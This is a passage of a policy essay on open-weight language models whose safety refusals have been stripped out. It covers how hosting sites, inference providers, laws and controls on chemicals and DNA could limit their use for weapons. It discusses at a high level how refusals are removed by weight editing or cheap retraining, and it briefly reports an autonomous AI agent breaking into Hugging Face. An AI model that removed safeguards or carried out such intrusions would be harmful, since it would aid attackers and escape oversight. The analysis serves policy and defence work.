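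The obvious weakness is that repackagers have already copied most popular originals. A precedent from image models suggests how many copies might return after a removal. Civitai, another hosting site, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people after changing its rules in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* traced re-uploads to Hugging Face. Based on those figures, at most about a tenth of the deleted models turned up there. The rest may have gone elsewhere or stayed on private machines, but many people evidently didn't bother to repost them on the biggest site.

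A host can find more of the copies on its own site by tracing what each model was made from. Most model pages name the original model, and some name the datasets used for retraining. Lin and colleagues used this information for their count, which let them flag a model if its page listed a dataset of harmful answers among its training material, even if the page never mentioned missing safeguards.

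A model's descent is a poor basis for deleting it automatically. The method flagged R1 1776 and several ordinary base models, and it wrongly classified a small Llama model with safety training as unsafe, apparently because Meta's description warned of unpredictable outputs. Fewer than half of the flagged models came with a configuration file, and the method relies on makers' honesty, since a maker who wants to avoid detection can leave out the parent's name. Comparing weights would be harder to evade, because a lightly modified model should remain numerically close to its parent.

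A short test could then confirm the suspicion. In a sample tested by Lin and colleagues, models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals answered 68% of harmful questions, while the models they came from answered 12.5%. Comparing a model with its parent avoids flagging one that was already permissive before it was modified. R1 1776 would pass this test if Perplexity's retraining changed only its political answers.

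Cost isn't a good reason to skip such a test. Lin and colleagues report that installing a model takes ten minutes or more. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 822 new self-labelled models without guardrails in April 2026, the busiest month in its data. At ten minutes each, one machine could install them all in about 137 hours, though running the questions would take extra time and the largest models would cost more to test. By comparison, checking all of the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in mid-2024 would have taken one machine over 13 years. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a similar tool, a working prototype that automatically finds apps on Hugging Face that can undress people in photographs. Judging an answer about weapons is harder than recognising a nude image, but the test only has to detect whether the model refused.

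None of this affects copies on other sites, and a third of the models in the cybercrime study had already spread to such sites. Frequent removals may also push people towards networks with no host. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes a system for sending weights directly between users' machines, which its developers built partly because they feared a government would restrict access to Chinese models.

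### Labels and search ranking

Of the models without safeguards that Lin and colleagues identified in 2025, 1,916 (16.5%) carried the tag "Not For All Audiences". This figure probably mostly reflects makers choosing to label their own work, often because it was sexual. Lin and colleagues read it as the share that Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its policy, but Hugging Face explained in a 2023 newsletter that the tag exists to spare people violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. Anyone can propose adding the tag, but the model's authors have to accept the change.

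The tag puts a message in front of the model's page, which ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* confirms users can click through. This protects someone who arrives by accident, but it also shows a person seeking help with a weapon which models to try. A label written for programmers would be more useful. It could say, for example, that a model answers most harmful requests, which someone building a chatbot may not realise when they pick it. However, anyone who repackages the model can easily drop the label from their copy.

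Lowering a model's ranking causes legitimate users little inconvenience, since those who know its name can still get it. Hugging Face lists this among its options for high-risk models, along with asking the maker to set the model to private, requiring approval for downloads and disabling access. The lower ranking applies to the "trending" page and users' feeds. It would have more effect if general searches also left out models stripped of safeguards unless the user asked for them.

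For application developers, the choices of the registry that makes models easy to install may matter more than those of Hugging Face. Only 14% of the applications that 10a Labs found mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, about a third as many as mention the registry. 10a Labs thinks the most popular family of stripped models is popular mainly because the registry offers it by default. If the registry dropped it, developers could still add the model by hand, but fewer would use it just for convenience. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) identifies a similar layer of intermediaries in the wider market for open models.

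### Checks before download

A platform could also require proof of age or identity. An age check might stop a curious teenager, and an identity check might deter an adult who doesn't want a record of the download. Both would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including researchers who study extremist groups and users who live under hostile governments. Neither check applies after the file is downloaded, so a single verified user can pass it to everyone else.

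Checking the identity of uploaders would be less intrusive than checking everyone who downloads. 10a Labs found only about a thousand makers, 61% of whom had posted a single model with its safeguards removed, while ThreatDown reports that more than 6,000 models labelled by their makers as having no guardrails were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Some makers would move to another site rather than give their names, but they would no longer reach the largest audience.

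Gating, which means requiring approval before download, is often less strict than it sounds. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, when an organisation gates a collection of models, the default is to approve anyone who agrees to share contact details. The person who removed a model's refusals would normally also be the one approving downloads of the stripped version. Gating could therefore help only if the platform set the conditions and somebody checked applicants' answers.

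Meta reviews requests for access to its models, which can take a few days according to its *Getting the models*. Such reviews also turn away people who may be harmless. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user posting as hallowheart, who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, had requested one of Meta's vision models for academic work on robots. Meta refused, and the user asked in a public forum whether more information would help. A determined person could avoid the review by finding an ungated copy.

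### Very large models need somebody else's computers

*GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article on the German site KIberblick, says that running the model, which has 753 billion weights, takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. At about 2.3 bits per weight, even this version must be heavily compressed, and it still needs over 13 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A few expensive desktop machines have enough memory, and an organised group could buy one, but most people would have to rent hardware.

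Inference providers can still act against misuse after a model has been downloaded from a hosting site, when the site no longer can. A provider that offers a fixed list of models can leave out those whose safeguards have been removed, filter requests to the others, and close the accounts of customers who misuse them, though those customers can still go to a competitor.

Providers that run whatever model the customer brings have a harder job. Exoscale's *Deploy gated model* describes the process at one cloud company. The customer supplies an access token, a kind of digital key, that lets Exoscale download a gated or private model from Hugging Face. Exoscale then runs the model from its own stored copy, so Hugging Face's approval is needed only once, and deleting the original later wouldn't affect Exoscale's copy.

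The natural time for a provider to check a model is when importing it. The provider could ask the model and its parent the same few dozen harmful questions, as a hosting site might, and compare the answers. If the model no longer refused, the provider could ask who the customer is and what the model is for, then keep a record of who ran it. A security company or a university should be able to answer in an afternoon. Reading customers' conversations would be far more intrusive, especially if the customer is a hospital. An automatic filter that stores only the requests it blocks would be a reasonable compromise. Companies that rent out bare machines can't easily see which model is running, so they could do little beyond verifying the customer.

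Some providers have a commercial reason to avoid voluntary checks, because they sell models that don't refuse requests. The service that commissioned its own stripped model charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one such product, according to 10a Labs. Developers could require in their licences that providers keep safeguards in place, which would at least give developers grounds to sue. But Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 web services they studied were already using models commercially in breach of the models' licences.

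Controls on providers cannot reach small models. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on an ordinary laptop with no provider and no connection. The controls would miss the models that people most often remove safeguards from, but they would cover the ones with the most specialist knowledge. They would therefore be useful for limiting misuse in advanced biology but would do little about common explosives.

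### Objections from researchers and from opponents of central control

After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face itself needed a model that would not refuse its requests, and it turned to GLM-5.2. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent that took tens of thousands of actions. To investigate, the company had to give a model large amounts of real attack data. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, advises other companies to set up an open-weight model in advance. A review that takes several days would be useless during a break-in, so any approval system should let defenders qualify beforehand.

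Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When guardrails go wrong* that the episode shows open models making people safer, and he accuses closed developers of lobbying to hinder their competitors. The episode is a strong example for open weights but a weaker one for stripped models, because accounts of it name GLM-5.2 itself and don't mention a version with its refusals removed. Platforms could restrict stripped models and still offer the original GLM-5.2.

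The worry about central control has better support. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* found that the platform had taken down models imitating the Chinese president's voice but left up equivalent models of the American president. A co-founder cited rules on political use and impersonation, which should have applied to both. Vague rules let a platform enforce them selectively to suit a government or an owner, and Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the platform's handling of models stripped of safeguards more of an issue. Platforms could address much of this worry by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for each removal and offering a working appeal. Hugging Face could start by explaining the October removal. It already accepts complaints about its decisions by email, and users can go to an outside dispute body.

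Even specialists are undecided. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker: "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### Is it worth slowing down casual users?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering such models to everyone. How much this difference matters depends on who is seeking the models. In an invented example, 100 people want a stripped model to plan violence. Eighty are casual and 20 are determined, and each determined person is ten times as likely to get dangerous help from it. Measures that turned away half of the casual group would stop 40 of the 100 people, but would reduce the expected number who get dangerous help by only about 14%.

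A 14% reduction is worth a change in search results, but not worth making every student and programmer show a passport. It makes sense for platforms and providers to use search ranking, clear labels and faster responses to reports for all stripped models, and to keep customer checks for the few that are large and capable enough to justify them.

Convenience probably matters to attackers too, since Livelsberger and the Delhi group both used ChatGPT. If a little extra trouble sends an attacker back to a hosted chatbot, they may still get some help, but the company has a chance to notice and act.

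## What do laws and controls on materials add?

Laws on AI developers can have the most effect before a model's weights are public, but so far few of them require much of developers who publish weights. After publication, governments can still prosecute people who save or share weapons instructions, and they can control the chemicals and DNA that an attacker needs. Only the controls on materials work equally well whether the instructions came from ChatGPT, a model on a laptop with its safeguards removed, or a library book.

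### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts open models from the documentation duties only. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, so not every open-weight model qualifies.

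The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

That threshold is high enough to miss some capable open-weight models. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to pre-train the larger gpt-oss. Each processor performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, so the total was probably no more than 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, and abilities would be a better test for weapons misuse than the amount of computation.

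Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories agree to assess four risks, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Conventional explosives are not a separate category. Signatories also agree to use safeguards that withstand attacks, including retraining, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. No refusal training has met that standard in independent tests, so a developer who publishes weights would need to show instead that the model is acceptably safe without its refusals. Meta declined to sign, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

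Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Qatar's re-alignment of Gemma fell far below that threshold, using about 120 billion tokens, while Google trained the largest Gemma 3 on 14 trillion. Removing refusals takes even less computing power. Vonk puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3 at $1,200, which would rent a processor for about 600 hours at $2 an hour. A third of the processor time OpenAI used for gpt-oss is 700,000 hours. The rule sensibly spares institutes that adapt a model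 to their own language, but it also leaves the makers of stripped models with no duties under this part of the Act.

### The American review that leaves out open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits, and recommended that officials monitor the most capable models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The advice did not bind developers, and President Trump revoked the executive order that had requested it in January 2025.

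The current policy comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons or explosives, and it states that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a mandatory licence.

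Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review framework officials drew up in August covers only closed-source models and does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending it to open-weight models. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

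The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this voluntary process already amounts to government approval for hosted models. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. A company that publishes its model's weights faces no such check or wait, even though the model, unlike a hosted one, can't be withdrawn later.

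The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption for open models. It argues that open and closed models have such different lifecycles that treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. This is a fair objection to reviewing whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a user can remove those refusals the day after release. The objection is much weaker when the review tests what the model can do with its refusals removed, since OpenAI ran that kind of test on gpt-oss.

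Competition with China is probably the larger motive. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour (protection from liability) for developers who publish weights. A safe harbour could also improve safety if developers had to publish a worst-case test to qualify.

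*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor with access to the weights before release could run the same worst-case test.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must publish a report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

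Both laws deal with disasters far larger than most terrorist attacks. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws this harm must come from a single incident. California also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Instructions for a common explosive would usually fall outside the law for both reasons, while help with a pathogen might fall within it.

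Several federal bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, House | Government evaluators test models first; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
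| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Outside organisations verify safety; government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | Developers of the most powerful systems must stay able to shut them down |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In negotiation in September | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws |

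A power to block a release matters most for open weights, because the regulator has no later chance to act. Of the bills, the MONITOR Act addresses this most directly. Senator Adam Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development, so it presumably would not cover smaller models.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the proposal would include civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models, and calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months. This summer, leading open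 models were four to seven months behind hosted ones in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best hosted models well before the main rules apply.

FRONTIER relies more on disclosure. A July summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes public reports on each new model's abilities and risks, government-licensed independent verifiers, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three. None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the September draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

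The kill-switch bill could be the strictest of all for open weights, perhaps without its sponsors intending it. As described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT but not with a copy of gpt-oss in somebody's office. Congress would need to decide whether the duty covers every copy, which would ban publishing those models' weights, or only the developer's own computers, which would change very little about open models.

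These proposals focus on large developers, so a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards would probably fall outside them. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would apply only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF. That threshold would protect universities and small companies from costs they couldn't bear. But the law would have to stop a dangerous model at the original developer, because it wouldn't cover the people who modify the model later.

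### Chinese models, and China's own rules

An American release rule binds Chinese developers only as far as they do business in the United States. The voluntary framework constrains them even less, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Congress could order American sites to stop hosting a Chinese model, but people could still get it from ModelScope in China.

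In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the report recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives. These measures would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers but would not limit weapons misuse, because the restrictions wouldn't affect someone planning an attack, and an American open model without its refusals would be just as useful to them.

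China regulates AI services more closely than it regulates published weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of some public services to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover someone in Ohio who downloads GLM-5.3. Passing the test also doesn't prevent someone else from later removing the model's refusals.

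China's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, recognises that models can spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that open models make misuse easier. The Chinese government also has considerable informal influence over companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. If China required developers to test models for weapons risks before publishing them, this would probably affect the supply of capable open models more than any of the American bills, because Chinese companies now publish so many of the best ones.

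### When weapons instructions are a crime

British law is strict about the instructions themselves. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack. People with a reasonable excuse, such as journalists and academic researchers, have a defence.

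In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that is by its nature designed to give practical help to a terrorist. The offence therefore covers a bomb-making manual but not a street map, even if an attacker would find the map useful.

A chatbot's bomb-making instructions would qualify too if the user saved them, whether they came from ChatGPT or a model with its safeguards removed. It is less clear whether the law covers someone who reads an answer on an offline laptop and keeps nothing, because the viewing offence requires the internet. Prosecutors could argue that asking a model to write the instructions counts as making a record. Most chat programs also save conversations automatically, so there would often be a saved copy.

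American law is much narrower, largely because the First Amendment protects most publication of facts. Under section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, teaching someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. Merely possessing the information isn't a crime under the section. In 2020 a US soldier in Kansas pleaded guilty to distributing such information over social media to people who included an undercover agent.

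Publishing information to strangers is harder to prosecute. The case over videos that the New Orleans attacker used may show this. *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri, lists one count of distributing information relating to making explosives, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and three counts about explosives and devices. The man is presumed innocent. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors will probably find it harder to prove what he wanted his viewers to do than to prove what he made.

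### Could the model itself be illegal?

No court appears to have decided whether a model file can count as a record of weapons information, but there is an argument that it can. Section 58 covers electronic records, and a file that produces bomb-making instructions on request arguably contains them in some form, much as a compressed document contains text that nobody can read until a program unpacks it.

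But a model's answer depends on the question and may be wrong, whereas a compressed document always unpacks into the same text. *R v G* also requires something designed to help terrorists, which a general-purpose model is not. Most importantly, removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge in place, so if the stripped version of Llama contained illegal information, the version Meta published would contain it too. Prosecutors would then have to treat every user of a large open-weight model as a suspect, or rely on something other than the contents of the file.

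Section 57 of the same Act offers that alternative by making it an offence to possess any article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. A model stripped of its safeguards, on a laptop next to a list of targets and a receipt for chemicals, could be part of such a case. Possessing the model would then be illegal because of what its owner seems to want it for, just as possessing a bag of fertiliser can be.

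In the United States, someone who posts a model stripped of its safeguards for anyone to download will rarely meet the legal test of intent. Makers can say the model is meant for novelists, researchers and people who dislike moralizing replies. A maker who sent the file to someone they knew was planning a bombing would face much greater legal risk, though a court would still have to accept that model weights are "information" about explosives.

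The British government took a more direct approach to child abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator made or adapted to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers information in electronic form as well as programs, so it can apply to a file of model weights. Prosecutors don't need to find any images. The government later proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this ability, because such testing could otherwise break the law.

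A similar offence for weapons would work less well. Someone who wants a model to produce abuse images typically retrains it on similar images, which leaves evidence of a purpose that is never lawful. A model stripped of its safeguards usually has no such special purpose. It answers questions about bombs because it answers questions about everything, and a chemist or quarry worker can have a proper reason to ask about explosives. Parliament could ban models deliberately trained on bomb-making manuals or advertised for attacks. That seems worth doing, since it would affect hardly any legitimate users. But nearly all the stripped models on Hugging Face would remain legal, and a ban broad enough to cover them would also catch security researchers.

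Police can enforce these offences most easily after seizing a computer for some other reason, because the offences give them no way to see who is running a model offline. Makers abroad are harder to prosecute, because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and Britain punishes much that American law permits.

### Controls on chemicals

An attacker who gets perfect instructions still has to obtain materials. In the earlier example with scarce information, a model raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 2.5%. If controls on materials halved the chance of completing the later steps, the same model would raise the chance of success only from 0.25% to 1.25%. The controls would halve the model's marginal risk, from 2 percentage points to 1.

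The EU restricts sales of explosive precursors, which are ordinary chemicals used in home-made explosives. Under a 2019 regulation, members of the public cannot buy the most dangerous ones above set concentrations without a licence from their country. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours. The UK has a similar system of licences and reports under its Poisons Act.

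Reports from sellers can work even without such a law. In 2011 an American chemical supplier became suspicious of an order from a student in Texas and contacted the FBI. Agents found that he had been researching explosives and possible targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. He had found his instructions online, years before chatbots could supply them, but the supplier could spot the suspicious order without knowing where he had learned what to buy.

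Michael Gann, who built bombs with an AI's help in New York, also had to buy his chemicals, as did the Delhi group. It is unclear whether European-style rules would have stopped either. Sellers can easily miss a small purchase of a chemical with many household uses, and most shop assistants aren't trained in chemistry. The truck that Matthew Livelsberger blew up in Las Vegas contained fireworks and fuel, which adults can buy legally in much of the United States. AI could also weaken the controls by helping a buyer seem ordinary, since models in the July benchmark answered most requests for help with avoiding detection.

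The United States has no general federal equivalent of the European limits on sales to the public. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme covered about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants and warehouses until Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then lost its power to inspect those sites, require security plans and check their workers against the terrorist watchlist. The lapse mainly increases the risk that someone will steal a large quantity of a dangerous chemical. It has less effect on the risk from lone bombers, who tend to buy small amounts from shops that the programme never covered. CISA and the FBI run a voluntary scheme that teaches staff at those shops what to look for and whom to call.

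Because common bomb-making instructions are already public, controls on chemicals are better suited to preventing attacks with explosives than any measure aimed at models. Chemical controls do not prevent attacks with knives, vehicles or legally bought guns.

### Screening orders for DNA

For pathogens, the most useful checkpoint is the purchase of synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually order pieces of it from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the purchase. A supplier can still refuse an order from a novice who has learned the theory from a model.

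Most countries leave this screening largely to the suppliers. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but private buyers could still use companies that don't. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. The UK published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a new biotechnology law.

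Voluntary screening has performed badly in at least one test. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless as sent, and assembling a working virus from them would take considerable skill, but screening this unreliable would not be much of an obstacle to someone with that skill.

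Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could alter dangerous proteins enough for screening software to miss many of them. Suppliers then updated the software, which caught about 97% of the altered versions most likely to work, and they can update it again as the design tools improve.

Desktop machines that print short stretches of DNA may eventually let buyers avoid suppliers, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines and check who buys them. Until then, the simplest gap to close is that a customer turned away by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen. A law requiring every supplier to screen would therefore achieve more than stricter checks at suppliers that already screen. It would have to apply in more than one country, because suppliers can post DNA abroad.
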